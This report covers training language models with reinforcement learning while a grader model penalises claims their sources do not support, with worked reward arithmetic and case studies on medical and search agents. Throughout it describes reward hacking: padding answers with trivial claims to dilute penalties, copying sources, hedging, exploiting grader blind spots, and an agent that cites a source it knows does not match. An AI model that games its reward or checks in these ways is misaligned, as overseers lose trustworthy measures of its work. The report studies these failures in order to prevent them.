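# Penalising unsupported claims with a language-model grader during reinforcement learning

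## How a penalty for unsupported claims enters the reward

Penalising unsupported claims during reinforcement learning is a way to train a language model to write only what its evidence supports. A second language model checks each text against a source, such as a document or a set of search results, and the training program lowers the text's score for statements that the source does not support. The penalty is needed because a model trained to raise its score can often do so by making things up. Developers have tried the method on summaries, medical answers, search agents and customer support.

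### Learning from a score

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy". It writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat each token as an action, the prompt plus everything written so far as the state in which the policy acts, and the finished response as one episode. The reward is a number that usually arrives only at the end of the episode. It may measure whether the answer is correct, how much people like it, or how many people would click on it. This is the main reward, as distinct from anything a designer adds later.

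Much of the recent work on support penalties uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, the reward function scores them all, and each answer receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

An update then makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. If four answers score 0.80, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60, the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the advantages are roughly 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Adding 0.3 to all four scores would not change the advantages, and neither would doubling every gap, since the standard deviation would double too. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that, as a result, two answers scoring 0 and 1 get exactly the same advantages as two scoring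 0 and 2, even though the second gap is twice as wide. The advantage also applies to the whole answer, so training reinforces an invented sentence if the answer containing it scores above average.

Many set-ups include a brake, the KL penalty. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the resulting objective as

expected reward − β · D_KL(policy ‖ reference model)

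where the reference model is usually the one that the policy started from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is large when the policy often writes text that the reference model would hardly ever have written, and β sets the price. This discourages drift into high-scoring gibberish. Against invention it is probably a weak defence, because language models write fluent unsupported sentences before any reinforcement learning begins, and the divergence charges little for habits that the reference model already has. There is also a theoretical limit. Kwa and colleagues (2024), cited in *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), showed that a KL penalty does not prevent exploitation when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, that is, when very large errors are not rare enough to ignore.

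This kind of exploitation is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The standard example, which Yang and colleagues retell, is a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded the agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled one small area, collecting the same items over and over, and never finished the race. Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition, which Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) build on in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. Under this definition, the reward used in training, R, and the true reward that the designer cares about, R*, form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. This condition is so weak that nearly any reward simple enough to compute will meet it for some policies. What matters in practice is whether training leads to a policy that R ranks higher and R* ranks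 lower.

A main reward that doesn't check responses against the source can give full marks to unsupported claims. If a designer rewards only correct final answers, a response that reasons from the retrieved passages scores the same as one that guesses right and then invents plausible evidence. Wang and colleagues describe such a reward as a compression that maps different behaviours onto the same number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score alike. Rewarding appeal instead of correctness is worse, because a vivid invented detail may score higher than an honest omission.

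*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports results for three search agents trained with rewards only for correct answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several look-ups to answer, the best agent scored 0.586 for agreement between its written thinking and the passages it had retrieved, and another, Search-R1, scored 0.564. These scores show that many unsupported claims remain when only correct answers are rewarded, but they do not show that the training caused them.

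The obvious fix is to add a term to the reward that checks claims against the source. This is the support term, and the model that computes it is the grader. Yang and colleagues warn that every component added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

### From a text to a verdict

The grader first splits the text into pieces small enough to check. Sentences are the simplest unit, but a sentence can be partly right, so many graders split the text into single claims. FActScore, a 2023 metric that *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) examines, uses a language model to rewrite a long text as a list of atomic facts, which are short sentences that each carry one piece of information. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" would become three claims, one each about her birthplace, her birth year and her prizes.

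The method used to split a response into claims can change its score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same set of biographies and obtained different numbers of claims and different FActScores. With one method, the original text supported only 86 per cent of the resulting claims. A policy trained with such a splitter would be penalised for some claims that the splitter invented.

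Splitting a text into claims also discards how the claims relate to each other. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* gives the example of two men named Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. A paragraph that mixes their lives describes no real person, but it can still get a FActScore of 100 per cent because Wikipedia supports each atomic fact about one Hanley or the other.

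The grader also needs evidence to check each claim against. If it uses the material given to the policy, it measures faithfulness, which is agreement with that source whether or not the source is true. If it searches for its own evidence, it measures factuality, which is agreement with the world, or in practice with the search results. A claim can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a report states that a trial enrolled 240 patients when the real number was 204. A faithfulness grader will accept a summary that repeats the wrong figure and penalise one that silently corrects it. The grader in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) tests faithfulness by checking each sentence of a model's reasoning against the context. The FactGRPO reward, which *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-examines, targets factuality.

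The grader then gives its verdict. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish graders that output a score directly from graders that write a critique, from which a program extracts the score. Writing a critique usually takes longer. A common tool for direct scoring is a natural language inference model, which takes a piece of evidence and a statement and returns the probabilities that the evidence entails the statement, is neutral towards it, or contradicts it. The neutral outcome matters most here because invented details are typically absent from the source, so a grader that penalises only contradictions will miss them.

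*Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) contains a fully written-out version of the calculation, though there it steers a search over candidate answers and does not train a policy. For every sentence and every snippet of evidence, the program forms a weighted sum of the three probabilities, with a strongly negative weight on contradiction. It keeps the best value over all the snippets and then averages over the sentences:

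score = (1/L) · Σ over sentences of max over snippets [ w_ent·P_ent + w_neu·P_neu + w_con·P_con ]

Suppose the weights are 1, 0 and −2. A snippet with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 gives the sentence a score of 0.86, and another with 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 gives it −1.55. The sentence keeps the 0.86, so one supporting snippet can hide a contradiction in another. Other formulas can have the same weakness. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which describes a medical reasoning system, limits how much the policy may retrieve, because otherwise the policy could attach many citations to each claim until one happened to fit.

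Instead of an average score, the grader can report the share or number of claims that lack support, or just whether there are any. The designer can also skip aggregation and reward each sentence separately. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* does this by giving the tokens in each sentence a reward of +1 or −1, which avoids reinforcing a bad sentence merely because the sentences around it are good.

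### Combining the verdict with the main reward

An answer contains T claims, of which U are unsupported. For example, the same prompt might produce a padded answer with a main reward of 0.80 and ten claims, three of them unsupported, and a clean answer with a main reward of 0.70 and six claims, all supported. Without a penalty for unsupported claims, the padded answer gets the higher reward.

*CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes a weighted sum of the separate rewards as the general practice in training for retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from passages fetched for it. Here that means subtracting a weight λ times the unsupported share U/T. The padded answer then scores 0.80 − 0.3λ and the clean one stays at 0.70, so the clean answer wins only if λ exceeds 1/3. At λ = 0.5, for example, the padded answer scores 0.65 and the clean one wins.

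Suppose the policy now adds ten trivial but supported claims to the padded answer, and the main reward stays at 0.80. The three invented claims are now three of twenty, so their share falls to 0.15 and the reward rises to 0.725. The padded answer wins again. Five extra claims would have produced a tie, and six would have been enough to win. A heavier weight increases the number of fillers required but doesn't stop the tactic from working, since any number above 30λ − 10 is enough. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

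| Rule | Padded | Clean | Padded, plus ten trivial claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.5 × unsupported share | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| Subtract 0.05 per unsupported claim | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Multiply by supported share | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Gate: zero if the unsupported share exceeds 0.2 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Gate: zero if any claim is unsupported | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

A penalty based on the number of unsupported claims can't be diluted, because adding supported claims doesn't lower that number. But it favours answers that say less, and an answer that makes no claims loses nothing. Under the rule in the table, a long answer with four unsupported claims out of forty loses 0.20, while a short answer with one out of five loses only 0.05, even though its share of unsupported claims is twice as high.

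Rewarding correct claims as well can counteract this. The reward in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives 1 for each correct claim and 0 for each incorrect one, then subtracts a fixed penalty ε for every claim made. A claim therefore raises the expected reward only if its probability of being correct exceeds ε. Without ε, no claim could lower the score, so the policy would maximise its reward by writing as many claims as possible, correct or not. However, a trivial correct claim adds the same 1 − ε as a useful one, so this version directly rewards padding. In the running example, ten trivial claims would add 10(1 − ε) to the padded answer's score.

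Multiplication ties the size of the penalty to the size of the main reward. An answer that was worthless anyway loses nothing by inventing, while a good answer has a lot to lose. Dilution still works, but in the example it takes fifteen fillers and not six. Designers often soften the factor. A customer-support agent described in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) has its reward multiplied by 0.4 + 0.6(1 − v), where v measures violations from 0 to 1, so even the worst case keeps 40 per cent. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), on image captions, has a factor exp(−c · max(0, n − n_free)) against hedging phrases, where n is the number of hedges and n_free an allowance of one per 90 words; past the allowance the discount compounds. The stated reason for multiplying is that the discount re-weights the answers in a group while leaving the underlying claim-based reward as it was. (A factor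 below one does need a reward that cannot go negative. Applied to a negative reward it is a gift.)

A gate makes one reward conditional on another. In Liu and colleagues' version, the policy receives the reward r_k only when a second reward r_l reaches a threshold t, and otherwise receives zero. A designer can withhold the main reward from unsupported answers, or withhold credit for support from wrong ones. *GRACE* (2026) uses a chain of gates, in which the policy earns credit for the evidence it selects and the answer it gives only if it first judges correctly whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient. Gates can help GRPO because, as *MedAgent-R1* notes, they split a group into high and low scorers, which gives a clear signal. But if every answer in the group fails the gate, all the rewards are zero, so the advantages are zero too and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

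Changing the weights in a weighted sum did not help in an experiment by Li and colleagues, who combined a main reward for correct solutions to mathematics problems with an auxiliary reward given to any response under 200 tokens. Trained on correctness alone, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters solved 63.4 per cent of held-out problems in at least one of four attempts. With the two rewards weighted equally, its responses shrank to a bare guess of nine tokens, and it solved 22.0 per cent. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 did no better, at 21.3 per cent, and taking the minimum of the two rewards gave 21.9 per cent. When the model earned the brevity reward only for correct solutions, it solved 58.1 per cent, with responses 44 per cent shorter than under correctness alone.

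This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If none of the sampled answers to a hard prompt is correct, the only rewards in the group are 0 and the auxiliary weight w, and the division cancels w. A weight of 0.1 then has the same effect as a weight of 1. The auxiliary reward here was for brevity, but the same arithmetic applies to any support term that the policy can satisfy without doing the task, and an answer that asserts almost nothing can satisfy most such terms. In another of the team's settings, which rewarded negative numbers as final answers, the 0.9 and 0.1 weighting was harmless for the larger model but very harmful for a smaller one, so a weight that has worked once may not work again.

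### When the grader is wrong, and when it is right

So far the grader has made no mistakes. Let it miss a share m of the unsupported claims and raise a false alarm on a share f of the supported ones. Of the U unsupported claims it then flags U(1 − m) on average, and of the T − U supported ones it flags (T − U)f. Adding these and dividing by T gives the expected flagged share:

f + (U/T)(1 − m − f)

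Under a share penalty, the constant f is the same for every answer, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group mean. This leaves the true share multiplied by 1 − m − f, which is 0.7 when m = 0.2 and f = 0.1. The padded answer's flagged share is 0.31 and the clean answer's is 0.10, so the gap between them is 0.21 instead of the true 0.30. The weight must now exceed about 0.48, rather than 0.33, for the clean answer to receive the higher reward, so a weight tuned on a perfect grader will be too low.

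With a count penalty, the false-alarm term does not cancel between answers, because it grows with the number of claims. If an answer makes T claims, U of them unsupported, and the grader has false-alarm rate f and miss rate m, the expected number of flags is fT + U(1 − m − f). False alarms therefore add to the expected penalty for every claim, including true ones. They affect the strict gate more, because a single flag fails the whole answer. If f is 0.05 and the errors are independent, an answer with six claims, all supported, fails 26 per cent of the time, and one with twenty fails 64 per cent of the time.

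Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the same formula for graders that pass or fail a whole answer, and note the same cancellation. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), errors mostly slow learning as long as 1 − m − f is positive, but at zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi add that with a KL penalty or a fixed training budget, the weakened signal also lowers the policy's final performance. A designer who knows both error rates can correct for these errors on average by subtracting f from the flagged share and dividing the result by 1 − m − f. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a correction of this type in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

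The analysis so far treats m and f as constants. This is the favourable case, because a policy cannot exploit errors that occur at random. But a language-model grader's errors depend on the phrasing, format and kind of claim. A policy that happens to produce a claim the grader wrongly accepts earns a higher reward, and then produces similar claims more often. This raises m as training proceeds. If m rises from 0.2 to 0.9 while f stays at 0.1, the factor falls to zero and the penalty no longer discourages invented claims, even though the grader has not changed.

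Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built errors into a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Random errors delayed learning, but accepting any answer that contained the word "python" brought the true success rate almost to zero. According to Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a policy first exploits the flaw with the highest product of two rates, how often the policy produces it and how often the grader accepts it. A grader's average accuracy on ordinary text, measured before training, is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be during training.

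Mistakes of this sort are grader error, and a better grader reduces them. In the dilution example, the grader judged all twenty claims correctly, but the worse answer still received the higher reward. This failure is a reward gap, and making the grader more accurate will not fix it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated grader errors from gaps in the reward in an experiment on medical questions, where the reward was based on checklists of what a good answer should contain. A weak grader wrongly gave credit more often as training went on. With a strong grader, that increase disappeared. Judges who applied the checklist preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but the same judges preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they compared the answers without the checklist. The trained model's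 answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less often correct, and the checklists put little weight on these faults.

A policy can also exploit reward terms that penalise unsupported claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* documents that true but irrelevant claims raise the FactGRPO reward. Copying the source word for word satisfies most faithfulness graders. The sentence-level reward in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* led the policy to write reasoning steps that were correct but added nothing, until the designers added a penalty for steps without new information.

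*Core* (2024) identified the general problem in evaluation before it arose in training. Adding statements that are trivially true or that reword a safe fact can raise a text's factual precision, the share of its claims that are supported. The paper proposes counting only claims that are informative and not duplicates. In the example, this would remove the ten fillers and return the padded answer's share to 0.3. The grader would also have to judge which claims are informative, and that judgement would have its own error rates.

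Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a designer also needs a measure of coverage, the share of the needed content that the text supplies. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured coverage against a list, written for each question, of the points that a useful answer should or may contain. They trained policies on different mixtures of rewards for coverage and support. Strict rewards for support produced answers that were better grounded but covered less. When only coverage was rewarded, answers covered more, but a larger share of their content was unsupported.

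## Correct answers reached without evidence: medical questions and search agents

A language model can often answer an exam question without looking anything up. If training rewards only the answer, the model can recall it from memory, run a search anyway, and write a justification that the search results do not contain.

*MedAgent-R1* gives an example question that asks for the best first treatment for a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who had a heart attack two years earlier. A policy trained only for answer correctness retrieved one guideline and correctly answered metformin plus empagliflozin. It made three supporting claims, but the guideline supported only the first. The second was that a named trial had shown a 38 per cent reduction in major cardiovascular events. The trial actually showed a 14 per cent reduction in those events and a 38 per cent reduction in cardiovascular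 deaths. The third claim, about kidney function, also came from memory but was roughly correct. A faithfulness grader would reject the last two claims.

### Medical answers

The policy in this experiment started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. It alternates between reasoning and searching clinical guidelines, drug labels, a medical knowledge graph and research abstracts. It then writes an evidence summary with numbered citations, followed by an answer. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 38,000 worked examples from two larger models, keeping only examples that had correct answers and mostly supported claims. Reinforcement learning followed on 12,000 further exam-style questions, with eight attempts at each. The full reward was

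reward = accuracy × gate + 0.2 · validity + 0.5 · faithfulness + 0.1 · conciseness

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For faithfulness, a natural language inference model estimates the probability that each claim follows from each passage it cites, and the claim's score is the highest of these probabilities. If every claim scores above 0.7, faithfulness is the average of the claims' scores. Otherwise, faithfulness is −0.5 and the gate closes, so a correct answer earns nothing. Validity is the share of searches that returned relevant text. Conciseness is a penalty that grows with the number of searches and reaches −1 at eight.

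Suppose the policy runs three relevant searches and writes three claims that each score 0.9. The reward is about 1.61 if the answer is correct and 0.61 if it is wrong. If the answer is correct but one claim scores only 0.3, the reward is −0.09, so a single unsupported claim lowers the reward more than a wrong diagnosis does.

| Measure | After fine-tuning | Outcome-only training | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
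| Accuracy on four exam benchmarks | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Medical correctness (0–5) | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Factual support (0–5) | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
| Composite of five scores (0–5) | 3.42 | 3.65 | 4.38 |
| Claims uncited or not supported by their citations | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Overlap with physicians' claims (F1) | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |

Training on outcomes alone raised correctness but lowered factual support by 0.43 points, to 2.82. The composite score, a plain average of five scores, still rose because gains in correctness, relevance and internal consistency outweighed the losses in factual support and in avoiding overclaiming. With the full reward, factual support rose to 4.55 and accuracy did not suffer. A model twice the size showed nearly the same pattern. Its share of uncited or unsupported claims rose from 15.2 to 30.5 per cent when trained on outcomes alone, but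 was 4.3 per cent under the full reward.

That share counts an uncited claim as a failure, even if a retrieved passage supports it. Some of the rise to 31.8 per cent may therefore come from dropped citations rather than invented claims.

The last row of the table addresses another concern, that the strict gate favours short evidence summaries. To measure coverage, three physicians listed the claims that a good summary should contain for each of 800 questions. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the policy's claims that match the list and the share of the list that the policy covers. Even if every claim matched, an F1 of 82.6 would require covering about 70 per cent of the list, so the policy did not achieve its low rate of unsupported claims by saying almost nothing.

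The grader used in training was a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, whereas GPT-5.5 measured the share of unsupported claims. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as a second judge, that share was 32.5 per cent for the outcome-only policy and 5.2 per cent for the full policy. Two physicians checked 300 claims and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91 per cent of them. The full policy is therefore unlikely to have merely learned the quirks of its grader.

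However, training and measurement used the same criterion, which accepts a claim if any one of its citations supports it. The conciseness term was meant to stop the policy from adding excess citations. When the researchers removed it, the share of unsupported claims rose only from 4.7 to 5.8 per cent, but that share does not measure excess citations.

Other ablations suggest that the gate and the additive faithfulness term both matter. Without the gate, 12.8 per cent of claims were uncited or unsupported, and with neither, 28.5 per cent were. The gate isn't enough on its own, since F1 was only 65.3 with the gate and a faithfulness weight of 0.1, compared with 74.2 with no gate and a weight of 0.5.

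Raising the weight to 1.0 increased F1 to 86.2, but accuracy fell to 74.1 per cent and *MedAgent-R1* reports hedging at that setting. This looks like the start of shifted hacking. At the chosen weight of 0.5, the researchers tested for vagueness by counting specific medical terms per sentence, and found 2.3, against 2.1 for the outcome-only policy. This suggests that the answers did not lose detail, but the count would not fall if the policy merely added "may" or "in some patients".

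Some evidence suggests that the difference matters for advice to patients. On 1,000 consultations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, outcome-only training raised accuracy by 9.5 points over the fine-tuned model but safety by only 0.8, which is within noise. The full reward raised safety by a further 13.2 points. GPT-5.5 did this scoring too, though with a rubric for the advice as a whole.

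### Search agents that skip links

Search agents can also reach the right answer without establishing all the facts that lead to it. Their training questions often form a chain, and an agent can solve the last few links while ignoring the rest. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) give a question that starts with a charity supporting three health organisations, moves through a hospital, a city of stone buildings, a bus depot and a highway, and asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. An agent rewarded only for correct answers never identified the city, which was Kingston, Ontario. It considered Ottawa and St Paul in its reasoning, then didn't mention the city in its final response. It still earned the full reward because its answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, was correct.

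The remedy, citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), uses the chain as a checklist. Before training, a language model splits each question into single-link statements, with placeholders for the people and places that the agent has to find. After each attempt, a grader applies three checks:

1. The agent's final response must name every person, place or thing that the statement refers to.
2. The web pages cited in the response must support the statement with those names filled in.
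3. Shared names must link the statement to the final answer, directly or through other supported statements.

In the last check, a program searches a graph, starting from the final answer and following names to supported statements, then those statements to further names. Anything it can't reach earns no credit. Otherwise the agent could earn credit by finding another city famous for its stone buildings and citing a page about it.

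The rubric reward is the share of statements that pass all three checks. Zhang and colleagues' training method, C-GRPO, combines it with correctness:

reward = 0.7 · correct + 0.3 · correct · (share passed / best share in the group)

A wrong answer always earns 0, while a correct one earns 0.7 without any support and up to 1 with it. Under the medical reward, by contrast, a well-supported wrong answer scored higher than a correct answer with one invented claim.

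Only correct attempts receive the extra reward because GRPO normalises rewards within each group. As with the brevity reward in the previous section, even a lightly weighted extra reward would dominate in a group with no correct answer, and training would reinforce whichever wrong answer satisfied the most statements. Zhang and colleagues say such groups are common early in training, when few attempts are correct and many exceed the length limit and score 0.

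Their ablations on a model with four billion parameters support the explanation. The numbers are percentages of correct answers on four search benchmarks.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Correct answers only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| C-GRPO | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| C-GRPO without the naming check | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
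| C-GRPO without the connection check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Rubric reward for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Rewarding wrong attempts left the agent worse than before reinforcement learning. Removing the connection check lowered scores by 2.4 to 6.3 points, because the agents learned to find things that fitted isolated statements but had nothing to do with the answer. Increasing the rubric weight from 0.3 to 0.5 also lowered all four scores.

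The medical reward gives credit for support even when the answer is wrong, and accuracy held up. A likely reason is that the medical policy already answered about 70 per cent of exam questions correctly when reinforcement learning began, so most groups contained a correct attempt that could score higher than the wrong ones. A search agent that starts with far fewer correct answers would have fewer such groups, so the same reward could reduce its accuracy.

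When every attempt in a group is correct, the 0.7 for correctness cancels out, and GRPO reinforces attempts based only on their share of supported statements. C-GRPO therefore rewards support most strongly on questions the policy can already answer. This is useful because the policy is most likely to take shortcuts on those questions.

Outcome-only training did particularly badly when the agents had a longer context than in training. At 64,000 tokens, the training limit, it raised a 30-billion-parameter agent's BrowseComp score from 12.2 to 16.0 per cent, but at 128,000 tokens it lowered the score from 20.5 to 18.9. C-GRPO raised the scores to 17.9 and 24.8. Under outcome-only training, the agent learned to stop early, making gradually fewer searches and page visits, so it gained little from a longer context. Under C-GRPO, the number of searches and page visits rose after an initial dip.

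Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements passed all three checks on BrowseComp questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents had solved. Of about ten statements per question, 4.5 passed for the fine-tuned agent, 4.0 for the outcome-only agent and 5.2 for the C-GRPO agent. The cited pages failed to support about 23, 29 and 20 per cent, respectively, of the statements whose names the agent had filled in. Outcome-only training increased unsupported claims here too, but by much less than in the medical experiment, and even with C-GRPO nearly half of the statements failed at least one check. The benchmark scores are more independent evidence, because these counts use the same checks as the reward, while GPT-5-Chat judged only whether the benchmark answers were correct.

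The rubric reward measures coverage. It checks only statements derived from the question, so it does not penalise invented details elsewhere in the response. The grader also pools all the cited pages before checking support, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence still counts. This could encourage an agent to cite pages in bulk, so the program reads at most 20 of them. In the comparison above, the C-GRPO agent cited 4.3 pages on average, against 3.5 for the outcome-only agent, which is far below the limit.

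A checklist can also lead an agent to accept a loose match. One question concerned a spy who accidentally revealed his identity to a group of foreign officers in Asia. In a response that Zhang and colleagues present as fully solved, the C-GRPO agent wrote in its reasoning that the article it had found describes a former acquaintance instead, then added "but we can cite that". The final answer was correct. The researchers checked the grader's support verdicts by hand on ten responses and found 95.1 per cent of them correct, but those responses came from the agent before reinforcement learning.

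### A verdict for each cited sentence

A reward can also score citations sentence by sentence. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains an eight-billion-parameter agent to write long research reports. These reports can't be rewarded mainly for a correct final answer, so a checklist of required content provides 50% of the total reward. Output format and citation quality contribute 20% each, and the number of searches contributes 10%.

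For the citation part, a language-model grader gives each sentence or cited passage two verdicts. "Citation recall" is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. "Citation precision" is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Both verdicts concern the link between one claim and its citation, so these terms differ from "precision" and "coverage" elsewhere in this report. If a sentence has no citation, the grader decides whether it needed one. The score for each claim is the harmonic mean of the two verdicts, which gives the following values.

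| Sentence | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited and fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited and partly supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited text relevant but not supporting | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Factual but uncited | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited and needing no citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row lets a model raise its score with filler. A transition such as "These findings have several implications" scores higher than a useful claim that its source only partly supports. Ten partly supported claims average 0.67, and adding ten transitions would raise the average to 0.83. Vagueness can also help, because the grader requires a citation mainly when a sentence contains something concrete, such as a number, a comparison or an attribution. The grader's instructions describe a fully supported statement as almost identical to the cited text, which favours copying.

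The average across claims makes up 60 per cent of the citation reward. The rest depends on whether citations point to real retrieved passages, whether the cited text is more than a fragment, how evenly the citations are spread, and whether the report has at least six distinct ones. A report that needs only two sources would therefore gain from citing four more. The gain is small, because spacing and number together account for at most 0.024 of the total reward, but GRPO can magnify a small difference when the reports in a group otherwise score the same.

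The three rules penalise an invented claim very differently. Suppose the policy adds one to a response with 19 fully supported claims. The medical reward removes all credit for a correct answer. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, the average drops from 1 to 0.95, which lowers the total reward by 0.006. CaRR deducts nothing unless the invented claim replaces a statement on its list.

During reinforcement learning, the report-writing agent's citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions rose from 83.9 to 91.5, and its citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the citation reward, because all the ablated versions kept the same citation reward and varied only how the researchers made or revised the content checklist. That checklist also requires facts backed by specific documents, so it could have improved the citations by itself.

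### Penalties for single steps

Two papers from 2026 describe methods called FaithRL. Both methods move the penalty from the whole response to individual reasoning steps, but they differ in how they define a bad step and how they use the verdict.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, the policy answers questions about a supplied text, and a step counts as bad if the text does not support it. Sentences get individual rewards of +1 or −1 only when the final answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, every token gets −1, no matter how well the text supports the reasoning.

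The method also resamples from the first unsupported sentence the grader finds. The program keeps everything before that sentence, and the policy writes a new continuation. Both versions share the same opening, so any difference in reward comes from the continuations. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, the new continuation scored higher than the old one in 83 per cent of cases.

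The gain in faithful answers depended on resampling. With the full method, an average of 79.8 per cent of this model's answers were faithful across five datasets. With the sentence rewards but no resampling, the figure was 67.2 per cent, barely above the untrained model's 66.2 and well below the 77.3 from outcome-only training.

On news questions, outcome-only training also made the small DeepSeek model's answers more faithful but its reasoning less so. With Qwen3-1.7B, the answers got worse too, falling from 90.1 to 81.8 per cent faithful on average. With the full FaithRL method, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's reasoning behind correct news answers fell from 21.0 to 7.5 per cent. Qwen3-32B, a different model from the training grader, judged these sentences.

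To test whether an unsupported step matters when the final answer is right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write new questions that built on such steps. The small DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59 per cent of them and Qwen3-1.7B to 49 per cent. These are worst-case figures, because GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each example and the researchers kept the one that the model failed most often. Still, they show that some of the faulty steps reflected misreadings that could lead to a wrong answer on another question.

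The step reward also had a loophole, the true but empty sentences mentioned in the previous section. One training question was which of two films had the earlier-born director. The policy repeatedly wrote that the directors' names and careers agreed with the supplied text, but never stated in its reasoning who was born first. The text supported most of those sentences, so this was a reward gap. The repetition penalty triggered at rates between 10 and 16 per cent across the three models.

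Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, also allow the policy to refuse. Some of their questions come with documents that lack the necessary evidence, and the correct response to those is "I don't know". The main reward depends on how the model performed before training. If it was correct at rate x₀ and gave wrong answers at rate y₀, then a correct response earns y₀, an unnecessary refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs x₀. On a question that the documents can answer, trying therefore beats refusing only if the chance p of being right satisfies

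p · y₀ > (1 − p) · x₀, or p > x₀ / (x₀ + y₀)

With x₀ = 0.6 and y₀ = 0.3, the policy should answer only when it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Before training, about two-thirds of its attempted answers were right, so the rule discourages guesses that are less likely to be right than its old average.

A grader checks whether each step relies only on the evidence that the question requires. A true but irrelevant statement fails, whereas the grader in the other FaithRL paper would accept it if it appeared in the text. The verdict scales the update and leaves the reward unchanged. In a response with a positive advantage, steps that pass get the full reinforcement, while steps that fail get only a fraction of it but are never penalised. In a response with a negative advantage, steps that fail take the full penalty and steps that pass take a reduced one.

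Gui and colleagues also argue that the usual objectives lead to extremes. A policy that maximises correct answers should never refuse, since a guess might be right, while one that minimises wrong answers can refuse everything. Their proof that faithful reasoning avoids both extremes assumes that using all the required evidence yields the correct answer and that using only that evidence prevents a wrong one. These assumptions held more than 80 per cent of the time in their tests. Compared with earlier reinforcement learning methods, theirs reduced wrong answers by 4.7 points on average and raised correctness by 1.6. They call the 4.7-point drop a reduction in hallucination, but it measures wrong final answers, not unsupported claims.

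This approach requires knowing in advance which evidence each question needs. Benchmarks made from chains of documents can provide that information, but ordinary medical questions and web searches don't. The step check also can't detect repetition, because a sentence that restates a required fact still relies only on required evidence.

### Did the policy use the evidence?

Most of these measurements compare finished sentences with their sources, so a policy could pass by choosing an answer from memory and then finding passages that agree with it. *MedAgent-R1* tested for this by replacing the retrieved passages with ones for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell from 75.1 to 58.5 per cent for the policy trained with the full reward, and from 74.6 to 69.4 per cent for the outcome-only policy. The size of each drop is approximate, because the starting figures match the averages over the complete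 benchmarks while the later ones come from 800 questions, but the difference between the two policies is far too large to be noise.

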